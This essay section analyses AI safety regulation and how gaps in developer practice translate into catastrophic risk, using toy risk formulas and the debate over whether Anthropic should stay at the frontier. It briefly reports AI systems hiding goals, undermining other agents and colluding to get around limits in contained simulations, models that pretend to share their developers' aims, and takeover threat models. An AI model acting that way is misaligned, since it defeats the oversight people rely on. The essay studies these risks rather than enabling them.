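The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds anyone who offers general-purpose models in Europe. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Companies may find it hard to meet the code's demand for measurable tiers, since their thresholds are rarely numerical, a complaint made by the Future of Life Institute's reviewers.

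The code also leaves room for some competitor clauses. Williams and colleagues read it as allowing a company to compare its models with open-weight models when deciding how well to secure its own. There is little point in guarding a model from theft if anyone can download an equally capable one. It is unclear whether the code allows the same comparison for other safeguards.

California's law has more force than a voluntary promise because the state can fine a company that breaks its own framework. The framework requirement applies to frontier developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million, so a startup with a dangerous model could escape it. The law also leaves much of the content to the company, so a developer could write a framework with generous exceptions, follow it and stay within the law. New York's law, as Blockchain News describes it, is also about publishing frameworks.

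The safety policy a company publicizes may not be the document that the law enforces. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy says the company addresses the requirements of laws like California's in separate compliance documents. Breaking the policy that raters score might therefore not violate California law.

The White House accord of September 2026 goes further on outside checks but has less legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement between President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the companies agreed to protections against unintended access to computer systems, and that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution"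 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord has since become more concrete. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the six companies have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House is considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. Until it does, a company could leave without breaking any law.

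Amodei wants Congress to go much further and pass a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. The law would also pace the development of frontier models and limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. It would raise the baseline for every American developer and remove the main excuse for competitor clauses, at least among American companies.

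How these rules affect a developer's baseline depends on who would replace that developer. The accord covers OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which would probably take over most of Anthropic's most advanced work. It does not cover Mistral or any Chinese developer, including the makers of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The minimum standard is therefore highest for a developer's most demanding customers and lowest for those who would switch to cheap open models.

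If Anthropic closed, the law would still require its large American rivals to publish frameworks and follow them. But no law described here requires them to give outside evaluators the access that Anthropic has given METR. They would also have one less reason to offer it if Anthropic were no longer competing with them for researchers.

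## How does a difference in practice become a difference in catastrophic risk?

Anthropic scored 0.38 points higher than OpenAI on the July 2026 AI Safety Index. The published grades don't show how much less catastrophic risk that implies, because nobody has measured how much risk changes with each point. If each point halved a developer's risk, Anthropic's would be about 23% lower than OpenAI's. If each point cut risk by 10%, it would be about 4% lower, and if each point cut risk by 90%, about 58% lower.

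Better grading alone wouldn't solve the problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's capabilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves. The amount of harm also depends on who uses the model, what they attack and how well their targets can defend themselves. The paper, by researchers from SaferAI and several other groups, draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Estimating a risk gap requires comparing the risks of different AI systems and measuring how much a safeguard reduces risk, and the paper concludes that current methods can't properly do either.

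Even a reliable probability of catastrophe for each developer would not be enough to estimate the total risk, which also depends on how the developers' risks combine. For example, a terrorist can choose among several companies' models, and a model that escapes human control could come from any of them.

### Misuse: attackers can shop around

Suppose the invented companies Alder and Birch have equally capable and equally popular models. Attackers who ask for help with a weapon succeed 2% of the time with Alder's model and 10% of the time with Birch's. How much Alder reduces risk depends on whether attackers seek out the model more likely to help them.

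| What attackers do | Success rate with both companies | Success rate with Birch alone | Alder's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use the model they already have | 6% | 10% | −4 points |
| Half look for the weakest model | 8% | 10% | −2 points |
| All look for the weakest model | 10% | 10% | none |

In the last row, Alder could make its safeguards perfect, or drop them, without changing the result. Cutting Birch's rate from 10% to 5% would halve the total risk. If attackers do compare companies, a careful company reduces the total risk more by getting its least careful rival to improve than by improving its own safeguards further.

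Real attackers are probably somewhere in between. Williams and colleagues think switching models is usually easy, but moving from a closed model to an open one may be harder because some models need more computing power or technical work to run. A determined group could manage the switch, but an impulsive individual might not.

The result also changes if Alder's model is the only one good enough to help attackers, because Alder's safeguards then determine the whole risk. A leader as careless as Birch would produce a 10% success rate instead of 2%. With no leader, the rate would be zero until another developer reached that level. A careful leader is therefore safer than a careless one, but riskier than no leader.

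This protection lasts only as long as the lead, which over open-weight models is roughly three to ten months. A leader's safeguards therefore buy time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives some numbers for how much that time might be worth. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people:

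- The median expert put the baseline chance at 0.3%.
- It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus.
- It fell back to 0.4% with a package of safeguards.

On these figures, the safeguards lower annual catastrophic risk by 0.85 percentage points. If one leading developer could provide all of that protection, a three-month lead would avert about 0.2 points of risk and a ten-month lead about 0.7.

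Even this overstates the leader's effect, because the experts were judging rules for the whole field. Their package required all frontier models to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If only one company adopted these measures, the benefit would be smaller, and after a time there might be none.

### Loss of control: any failure is enough

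Suppose that any developer's model could escape control and cause a catastrophe, whatever the others do. The total risk is then

R = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the chance that developer i causes a catastrophe in a given period, and Π means multiplying the terms together. The product is the chance that every developer avoids disaster. With five developers at 5% each, it is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the total risk is 22.6%.

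The table replaces one of the five with a more careful or a more careless developer. The percentages are only illustrative.

| That developer's own risk | Total risk with it | Total if it leaves and nobody replaces it | Total if a 5% developer replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20.2% | 18.5% | 22.6% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 18.5% | 22.6% |
| 10% | 26.7% | 18.5% | 22.6% |

With the careful developer, catastrophic risk is 2.4 percentage points lower than with its replacement, but 1.6 points higher than if its place stayed empty, so the case for it depends on a replacement arriving. Its exit would raise total risk only if the chance of a replacement, multiplied by the replacement's 5% risk, exceeded the developer's own 2% risk. That requires a chance above 40%. The careless developer adds risk compared with either a replacement or an empty place.

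What counts as a replacement is unclear. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably take most of its customers, and no new company would need to appear. If their chance of losing control of their AI stayed the same as they grew, the total risk would fall to 18.5%, as though nobody had replaced Anthropic. If that chance grew with the number of copies running or the number of large training runs, the total would be higher than 18.5% because of the added customers. A developer's closure can therefore reduce the total risk even if competitors easily take over its business.

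A developer's influence on its rivals can matter as much as its own conduct. Suppose the careful developer's research and example cut each of its four rivals' risk from 5% to 4.5%. The total risk would be 18.5%, the same as if the careful developer had never existed. If competition with it instead made the rivals hurry and raised each one's risk to 5.5%, the total would be 21.8%. In both cases, the half-point change at each rival moves the total by about as much as the careful developer's own risk does.

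The formula also assumes that the developers' failures are independent. But developers use similar training methods and hire one another's staff, so a hidden flaw in a common technique could make all their models fail together. In the extreme case, a single flaw with a 5% chance of existing would account for all the risk at every developer. The total risk would be 5% whether there were two developers or ten, and the careful developer's exit would not change it. Finding the flaw and telling the others about it could reduce the risk, so a company's published safety research could matter more than its careful handling of its own models.

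### Loss of control: one winner decides

Some people expect that whichever company first builds a sufficiently powerful system will determine the outcome for everyone. On this view, the total risk is the average of the companies' risks, weighted by each company's chance of being first. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong started by a critic of Anthropic, one commenter imagines an Anthropic employee who reasons this way. The employee thinks the chance of doom is 15% if Anthropic builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas, and 30% if another company does.

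The 15-point difference applies only if Anthropic wins, so Anthropic's existence reduces the risk by less than 15 points. If it has a 20% chance of winning, the total risk is (0.2 × 15) + (0.8 × 30), or 27%, compared with 30% without it. That is a reduction of three points, provided that Anthropic doesn't speed up the race.

If Anthropic's presence speeds up AI development, the extra haste must add less than three percentage points to the total risk for Anthropic to reduce risk overall. That is a small margin, because haste affects the other 80% of cases too. If competition from Anthropic raised its rivals' risk from 30% to 34%, the total would be 30.2%, slightly worse than in a world without Anthropic.

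The result is different for Anthropic's rivals under the same assumptions. Suppose OpenAI has a 30% chance of winning and, if OpenAI vanished, the other developers would split that chance in proportion to their own. Anthropic's chance would rise from 20% to about 29%, and the total risk would fall from 27% to 25.7%. OpenAI's presence would therefore add 1.3 points of risk, before counting any effect on the speed of the race.

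A reply in the thread points out that other companies could still build AGI after Anthropic does. Suppose a world that survives the first system faces another 20% chance of disaster from later ones. The total risk is then 32% if Anthropic is first and 44% if another company is. The difference shrinks from 15 points to 12, and the benefit of Anthropic's presence from 3 points to 2.4. The first company might also shape the rules and expectations for later developers. If Anthropic being first cut the later risk from 20% to 10%, the benefit would rise to 4.1 points.

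The weakest number in the illustration is the 30%, which should be the risk from whichever companies would win in Anthropic's place. These would probably include OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic leads OpenAI by at most 0.3 points in the index's three catastrophic-risk domains, which is weak evidence that the risk would double. If the right figure were 18%, Anthropic's presence would lower the total risk by only 0.6 percentage points, and a slight acceleration of the race would outweigh that reduction.

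People also disagree about whether the outcome will depend on a single winner. The three leading companies' models are nearly equal in capability, which suggests that several companies will have similarly dangerous systems at the same time, and any of them could fail. But if AI sharply speeds up its own development, a lead of a few weeks might become decisive.

### Stolen weights

A published policy binds the company that wrote it but not someone who steals its model, and the thief can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Security can therefore matter more than any other practice.

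Suppose that a model with no safeguards would create a 1% chance of a mass-casualty attack each year, and that the developer's safeguards cut this to 0.1%. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that someone steals the weights and makes them available to attackers.

| Change | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37% |
| The developer makes its safeguards perfect | 0.30% |
| The developer halves the chance of theft | 0.24% |

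Perfect safeguards would do less good than halving the chance of theft, because most of the remaining risk comes from the stolen copy.

Theft can also add to the risk of losing control, because it creates another developer. Suppose the careful developer has a 2% risk and its four rivals have 5% each. If a thief stole the careful developer's model and ran it with a 20% chance of losing control, the total risk would rise from 20.2% to 36.1%. A 10% chance of such a theft would add about 1.6 percentage points on average, roughly as much as the careful developer adds by operating. The careful developer's tests and safety research would not reduce this added risk unless the thief copied them.

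Several things limit the danger from model theft. A hostile government would probably keep a stolen model secret instead of passing it to terrorists, and a thief would still need a large stock of chips to run many copies. Theft also matters less if similar models are already available to download.

A leading developer with excellent policies but mediocre security might therefore add more risk than a less careful company some months behind it, because anyone who stole the leader's weights would have a model that nobody else could download.

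Yet raters have little evidence on security, so the practice gap with the most direct route to a risk gap is close to unmeasured.

### What risk models can supply

SaferAI and others hope to replace invented numbers like these with estimates, following the nuclear industry's example. SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* says that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its first systematic estimate of reactor accident probabilities in 1975. Critics attacked the study, and the commission partly rejected it in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed most of the accident risk, and the accident at Three Mile Island later that year began with such events. Regulators later set a limit of one in 10,000 per year on the chance of damage to a reactor's core.

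Cyberattacks are the most developed case for AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack. Each one multiplies four quantities:

- the number of attackers
- how many attacks each one attempts in a year
- the chance that an attempt succeeds
- the damage from a success

Experts then estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI able to solve a hacking task of a given difficulty. The AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine.

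Estimating one scenario with human experts cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, so SaferAI used language models as simulated experts for the others. For the scenario both groups estimated, the human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. In the two scenarios where AI seemed to lower the damage, the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder the attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline figures, which may have distorted the result. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

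A bigger limitation for comparing companies is that these risk models assume attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so they leave out developers' safeguards. Two developers whose AI models did equally well on the hacking tasks would get the same risk estimate, even if one blocked almost every attacker and the other blocked none. An analyst could add a term for the share of attackers who get through, but someone would first have to measure that share against real criminals or convincing substitutes.

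Models of biological attacks are simpler. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for GovAI, estimates the chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic. It multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would avoid being caught or stopped, and the share who would try in a given year. The remaining parameters are the chance that an attack spreads and the number of people it would kill.

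Righetti then supposes that AI enables another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. Without new safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the work and estimated a similar rise, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

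These results roughly agree with the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, in which the risk rises about fourfold or fivefold. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute helped run Righetti's survey. Righetti's 90% range for the risk with AI is also very wide, from 0.15% to 13%, an almost 90-fold spread. Even a twofold difference between two developers would be small compared with that range.

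Experts can also misjudge how close a danger is. In the institute's study, the median expert thought the yearly risk would reach 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to do this after 2030, but when the institute checked with SecureBio, it found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

People also disagree about whether detailed models are worth the effort. In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a critic argues that experts who estimate total damage directly would probably do better than a model that multiplies many small estimates. The critic says the small estimates leave out effects that could completely change the answer, such as more criminals joining in once attacks prove profitable, or companies spending more on defense. SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow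 questions easier, and that separate estimates show which step of an attack produces the risk. They admit they don't know whether this advantage remains after the estimates are multiplied together. The critic has the better argument if the goal is a single total, but SaferAI's approach is more useful for choosing which safeguard to improve.

Jackson and colleagues describe further problems with all such models:

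- They may give lower bounds. Each covers a few scenarios, so the total leaves out every route that nobody modeled.
- They usually treat their parameters as independent. An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Ten parameters have 45 pairs that could be related, and estimating all those links would take more data than anyone has.
- Nobody can check them against outcomes. The catastrophes haven't happened, and records of near misses are poor.

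They also offer a partial way around this. Models that disagree about the total damage may still agree on which of several safeguards would help most, and that may be enough for a decision. Similarly, an analyst comparing two developers needs to know which one carries more risk before estimating the exact amount. Ziosi and colleagues add that risk management standards accept estimates in words or broad bands as well as in numbers. An honest comparison might describe one developer's risk as "probably lower, by less than half" instead of giving a figure to the nearest tenth of a percent.

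Risk modeling is furthest behind for loss of control. There is no historical record to start from, and no agreed list of the steps an escape would involve, comparable to the standard list of hackers' techniques that cyber risk models use. SaferAI is taking a more qualitative approach. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests whether a score can predict bad behavior in contained simulations, such as AI systems hiding their goals, undermining other agents or working together to get around limits. It uses simulations because nobody can safely observe the real event. A score that predicts this behavior could help to compare AI models, but it would not be a probability of catastrophe.

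*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses methods from safety engineering that examine how the parts of an organization control one another, instead of testing only the model. These methods suit a comparison of companies because a failure of oversight inside a company can be as dangerous as a flaw in its model. But they identify ways control could break down, not the values of pᵢ in the formula. The 2% and 5% in the examples therefore aren't based on measurement, and neither would be any figure a company gave for itself.

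### Which practices have measured effects

Evidence about what safety practices achieve ranges from direct tests to plain argument.

| Practice | Best evidence of its effect | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | Gray Swan's tests of how often a single attempt gets past a model's biological safeguards | Measured, in tests |
| Closed weights, jailbreak protection and DNA screening across the field | Experts expected the yearly epidemic risk to fall from 1.25% to 0.4% | Forecast |
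| Training a model not to cheat or escape | Rates of misbehavior in simulations and staged tasks | Measured, in tests |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | They can reveal a danger, but lower the risk only if the company acts on the result | Argument |
| Security of weights | Theft would cancel most other protections | Argument |
| Risk committees, audits and whistleblowing policies | Other high-risk industries rely on them | Argument |

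Company ratings give the most weight to practices in the lower half of this table, partly because those are the ones a company can describe in a document. These practices may still be the most important, because a working audit might prevent a disaster that no safeguard would catch. Nobody yet knows how often that would happen.

Randomized trials come closest to connecting a model with real harm. In 2025 the research group Active Site tested how access to language models affected people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results better than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

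The institute also asked the forecasters about a worse result. If a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful, they thought an outbreak would be twice as likely. They expected risk to rise less than skill, presumably because an attacker also needs the intention, the materials and the luck to avoid being caught. On these figures, a developer whose safeguards removed the entire fivefold advantage would halve the risk of an outbreak, but only if attackers couldn't get the same help from another company's model.

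## Does being safer than the replacement justify staying at the frontier?

If closing a developer would make the world more dangerous, it has a reason to stay open, but that reason may not be sufficient. The company might do more good by leaving the frontier and working only on safety. Some people think no company has the right to impose such a large risk on everyone, however bad its likely successors are. Most of the debate concerns Anthropic, which has the best safety grades and employs two of the people who have argued most carefully for having cautious companies at the frontier.

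### How much can one careful company change?

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, described five levels of effort the world might put into keeping AI under control. His AI forecasts were the second most accurate of 413 entries in 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

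| Plan | What happens | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled rise in AI abilities | Many governments |
| B | The US government secures one to three years for focused safety work | The US government |
| C | The leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety work | One company's leadership |
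| D | A small team inside a company works on safety with limited computing power and little support | A few employees |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | Nobody |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Plans A and B depend on governments, so a company can lobby for them but can't carry them out. The 68-point difference therefore overstates what a safer developer could achieve on its own, since developers could differ only in which of Plans C, D and E they follow.

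Plan C needs a company that has a lead and is willing to use it up. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a technical plan for that situation, assumes a leader willing to make major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. Anthropic comes closest to this description, but it led the Intelligence Index by only three points in late November, and the delay it announced that month lasts six weeks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also do a lot of safety research and testing, so all three probably belong somewhere between C and D. xAI's much lower safety grades suggest that it is closer to E. The gap between xAI and the leaders is clearer than any gap among the leaders, both on Greenblatt's scale and in the ratings.

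Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly try to advance Plans C and D, and he stresses the role of staff and leaders inside AI companies. This view supports having careful people at whichever company is ahead, but it doesn't show that they need a company of their own.

A commenter on LessWrong made a much rougher guess about the companies themselves. They estimated that if an average AI company's effect on the future is −100 for each dollar it spends, Anthropic's is −75. They thought that most companies care about 10% as much about safety as they should, and that Anthropic cares about 15% as much as it should. On these numbers, Anthropic is harmful, but less so than its competitors, and its exit would help unless rivals took over more than three quarters of its spending.

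The commenter also thought there was a significant chance, though below 50%, that Anthropic does the most damage of any company, because its reputation for safety could make regulation seem unnecessary. Another person in the discussion thought every company's number was negative, with uncertainty spanning orders of magnitude. The units are invented, so these guesses can't establish whether Anthropic should close, but they do show that someone can accept that Anthropic is the safest developer and still want it to close.

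### The case for staying

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, much of it studying AI risk. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design the principles that shape Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he judges that the company is "net positive in expectation", though he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

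He argues that frontier companies are unusually well placed to do certain useful things, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. They can study the newest models and publish what they find, demonstrate frightening model behavior, set good examples for the industry, and tell governments when to worry. He thinks these benefits outweigh Anthropic's part in speeding up the race and building risky systems, and that today's AI industry would be worse without it.

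Carlsmith adds several caveats, mostly in footnotes. He is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. He also warns that anyone imagining the industry without Anthropic has to consider what its staff would do instead. They might work on safety at other companies, in government or at nonprofits, and Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who care most about safety.

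That caveat could reverse the conclusion. In the earlier illustration of losing control of AI, replacing a careful developer with an ordinary one raised the total risk from 20.2% to 22.6%. But suppose the careful developer's former staff joined the five companies operating in its absence and cut the risk at each from 5% to 4.4%. The total would again be about 20%, eliminating the careful company's advantage. Nobody knows whether a few hundred people spread across five companies could do that. They would have less power than at a company that shared their priorities, but they would be working where the risk was higher.

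Karnofsky made a more general case in his 2023 *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, before he joined Anthropic. He imagined a company that is moderately competitive and much more concerned about safety than its peers. It could earn money to pay for safety research, work out good practices for others to copy, and give safety-minded people experience that would make them influential elsewhere. If it gained a lead of several months, it could use its own AI systems to do a huge amount of safety research before anyone caught up.

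He thought such a company need not speed up the race much, as long as it never released anything more advanced than its competitors already had. This part of the argument no longer applies to Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5.2 is the top-ranked public model. Carlsmith reports some evidence that early investors believed Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier. He thinks it did take costly steps to hold back, so its reluctance was probably genuine, but it didn't last.

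Other parts have held up better. Anthropic earns money, and the spread of safety frameworks is some evidence that companies copy one another's practices, although they have also copied ways of relaxing those frameworks. Karnofsky himself called helping an AI company the "trickiest and highest-downside" idea on his list. A company can do almost unlimited harm, and outsiders have no reliable way to tell whether its leaders will behave well. He wrote that until AI is dangerous enough to kill everyone, there is nearly always an argument for moving fast today to do good later.

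### Does a careful company speed up the others?

In 2023 a critic replying to Karnofsky's playbook guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought powerful AI three to five months closer, mostly by pushing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 early. Each new product then pressured other developers to match it. The critic also thought a careful company would end up opposing any real slowdown, because it has to attract investors and staff who want progress.

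Karnofsky answered that releasing a product some months early doesn't bring transformative AI forward by the same number of months, since research at OpenAI would have continued whether or not the public could use ChatGPT. An earlier release also gets politicians' attention earlier, which helps anyone who hopes for regulation. He did accept that the worry had once been serious. It gave him a more negative view of careful AI companies in mid-2022, and he became less worried once ChatGPT had started the rush anyway.

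His change of view points to a distinction the debate often blurs, between whether it was wise to found Anthropic and whether it would be wise to close it now. When the critic was writing, OpenAI and Anthropic had almost no close competitors, so an extra company could have made a large difference to the pace. Now the best models from the top three developers are within four points of each other on the Intelligence Index, and several other developers are months behind, so one more competitor adds less pressure. Even if Anthropic's founding did a lot of harm, closing it wouldn't bring back the lost months.

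The objection still has force for a leader, because a company that releases the best model sets the target for everyone else. Anthropic has done this more than once in 2026. It could reduce the competitive pressure without shutting down if it went back to the policy of releasing nothing better than what others already offer.

### Would others really build it anyway?

The same critic distrusted any argument that "others would have done this bad thing anyway", because it requires too much certainty about a world nobody can observe. A new company also has effects that are hard to trace. It may convince investors that the market has room for more companies, or show other founders that they can catch up with the leader.

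Karnofsky replies that most people pushing AI forward don't believe in existential risk or don't care about it. Their plans don't depend on what worried people decide, so a worried person who stays out achieves little. He admits that a world with fewer people building AI would be better, but he doesn't think his own choice could bring it about.

The evidence that others would build models as good as today's is overwhelming, since OpenAI and Google already have. The prediction is much less certain for the systems of two or three years from now, which will depend on investment, government decisions and research that hasn't happened yet. A leading company influences all of these. People who defend staying at the frontier on the grounds that "others would do it" are usually talking about future systems while relying on evidence from present ones.

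A company could also leave the race and keep working on safety. Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out unilaterally and turn entirely to advocacy, or to safety research that it gives away. For a company deciding whether to stay, this option is a better comparison than the one in a risk gap, which assumes that the company vanishes. As GovAI notes, Anthropic has argued that it would lose its ability to do safety research if it fell behind. Open-weight models only months behind the leaders weaken this argument somewhat, because a company that had left the race could still study fairly recent systems, though it could not study the newest ones or test its ideas while training them.

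### What if every company falls far short?

In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They were speaking for themselves, but they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have long warned that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. They found real differences between the frameworks. They praised Anthropic for admitting that tests can miss a model's full abilities and for planning to secure its weights, and Google DeepMind for discussing models that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

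But they found that Google DeepMind's framework had the same fundamental gaps as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. None of the five had a process for estimating the probability of a disaster, or adequately accounted for dangerous abilities that tests miss. They compare the task to crossing a minefield, where a company needs to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and somehow avoid the ones it can't yet detect. The frameworks mostly attempt the first. They write that for superintelligence, addressing "almost all catastrophic threats" would still be a failure.

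They don't say that the differences between companies are irrelevant, but someone who accepts their argument could easily conclude that, because if every developer is heading for disaster, it matters little which one gets there first.

Karnofsky rejects the assumption behind this conclusion. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that he doesn't think disaster is nearly certain without dramatically better safety measures than anyone is on track for. He expects small improvements to reduce the risk by small amounts. According to a summary of his July 2025 interview with Wiblin, a host at 80,000 Hours, he sees a roughly 50% chance of things going well even if humanity remains reckless.

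To see why this disagreement matters so much, suppose a set of safety measures halves the odds of a catastrophe. A 75% risk, or odds of three to one, would fall to 60%, or odds of 1.5 to one.

| Risk without the measures | Risk with the measures | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 1 point |
| 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| 50% | 33% | 17 points |
| 7% | 3.6% | 3.4 points |

The same measures do about 17 times as much good if the starting probability is 50% as they do if it is 99%. So two people can agree on how much more careful Anthropic is and still disagree about whether the difference matters, and better ratings of companies wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

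Carlsmith agrees that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He describes the best available plan as getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem for their makers. But he doesn't conclude that all companies are equally bad, and he would feel less comfortable working at some of Anthropic's competitors.

Collman and colleagues also complain, more narrowly, that Anthropic had never published an estimate comparing the risk it causes with the risk it prevents. This complaint is harder to answer. The risk reports Anthropic now has to publish are a step toward such an estimate. A company that defends its existence by comparing itself with its replacements should be able to show this comparison too, even if the numbers are rough.

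### An excuse that every company can use

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They did not ask any company to slow down yet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories agreed that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

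Each company's reason for continuing is that the others will. If four companies all reason this way, the pressure they describe comes largely from one another. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

"We are safer than our replacement" is a better argument than "others would do it anyway" because not every company can truthfully make it. The least careful company can't, since its replacements would be at least as careful. On the July 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic is the only one of the top three that clearly scores above its likely successors. But companies can choose which measure to quote. OpenAI could cite SaferAI's ratings for preventing loss of control, on which OpenAI's written promises score higher than those of its likely successors.

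Carlsmith and Karnofsky both deny that the race is a true prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith considers the idea that Anthropic should follow the policy it wants everyone to follow, and so drop out. He replies that some competitors say they would charge ahead whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic can't influence them by setting an example. Karnofsky similarly worries that some close rivals would exploit a pause. One skeptic quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* said more bluntly that "Elon Musk would never slow down."

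The July statement makes this reply less convincing for the companies nearest the front. These rivals would take over most of Anthropic's work, and they say they would like to slow down together. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that pacing AI development was "in everyone's interest". He also said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, so a company can stop alone, at least briefly.

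Karnofsky's reply may still apply to xAI and some developers of open-weight models. But the best open models are roughly three to ten months behind the frontier. If the leading companies slowed down together, those developers would need some months to catch up, which is about as much time as Plan C requires.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many signatories want the option of a pause, not a pause itself. A conditional promise to pause is a better test of a developer's intentions than a signature. Lawfare reports that Anthropic has said it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a promise commits a developer to little if the others refuse, and it makes their refusal visible. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all made the same promise, none of them could still use "the others won't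 stop" as an excuse. They would still need a way to verify compliance. Lawfare's author argues that uncertainty about antitrust law also discourages companies from cooperating on safety.

### The people making the case

Anthropic's defenders often have a financial interest in the answer. Karnofsky disclosed in his playbook that his wife is Anthropic's president and owns significant equity in Anthropic and OpenAI. After he defended the new Responsible Scaling Policy, a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was astonished that people could write such long replies without mentioning that Karnofsky and Amodei stood to become billionaires when the company went public. Scientific American reported that Anthropic's June call for a pause mechanism came days after it confidentially filed to go public, and that some researchers suspected a business strategy.

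Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith planned to keep his finances such that he could comfortably leave and watch the company's shares lose value. He also arranged to write about AI without the company's approval, except about his own work there. But he admitted that colleagues, salary and equity could still change his views, and he already owned other investments that would benefit from AI.

A conflict of interest doesn't make an argument wrong. Readers can check Karnofsky's reasoning about ChatGPT's release for themselves, whoever pays him. The conflict matters more for claims that rest on personal judgment. Carlsmith's central claim is one of these, since it rests on a feeling nobody else can verify, that of feeling worse when he imagines the world without Anthropic.

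Readers without an obvious stake reached different conclusions. One thought Carlsmith had made a complete case for not working at Anthropic and then ignored it. Another, who said they had no personal stake, was inclined to agree with Carlsmith.

### A risk that no company should impose

Carlsmith thinks advanced AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could be the company that does it. He believes no private company should be in a position to impose this risk on everyone alive, and he supports efforts to prevent this. He writes that in a wiser world, governments would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. He thinks the medical and economic benefits don't justify the danger, and that the only good reason to try is that somebody else might do it first.

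Yet he doesn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own. These views are compatible, because a person can want a rule that binds everyone without thinking it wise to follow the rule alone. Someone may favor nuclear disarmament, for example, and still oppose disarming while other countries keep their weapons.

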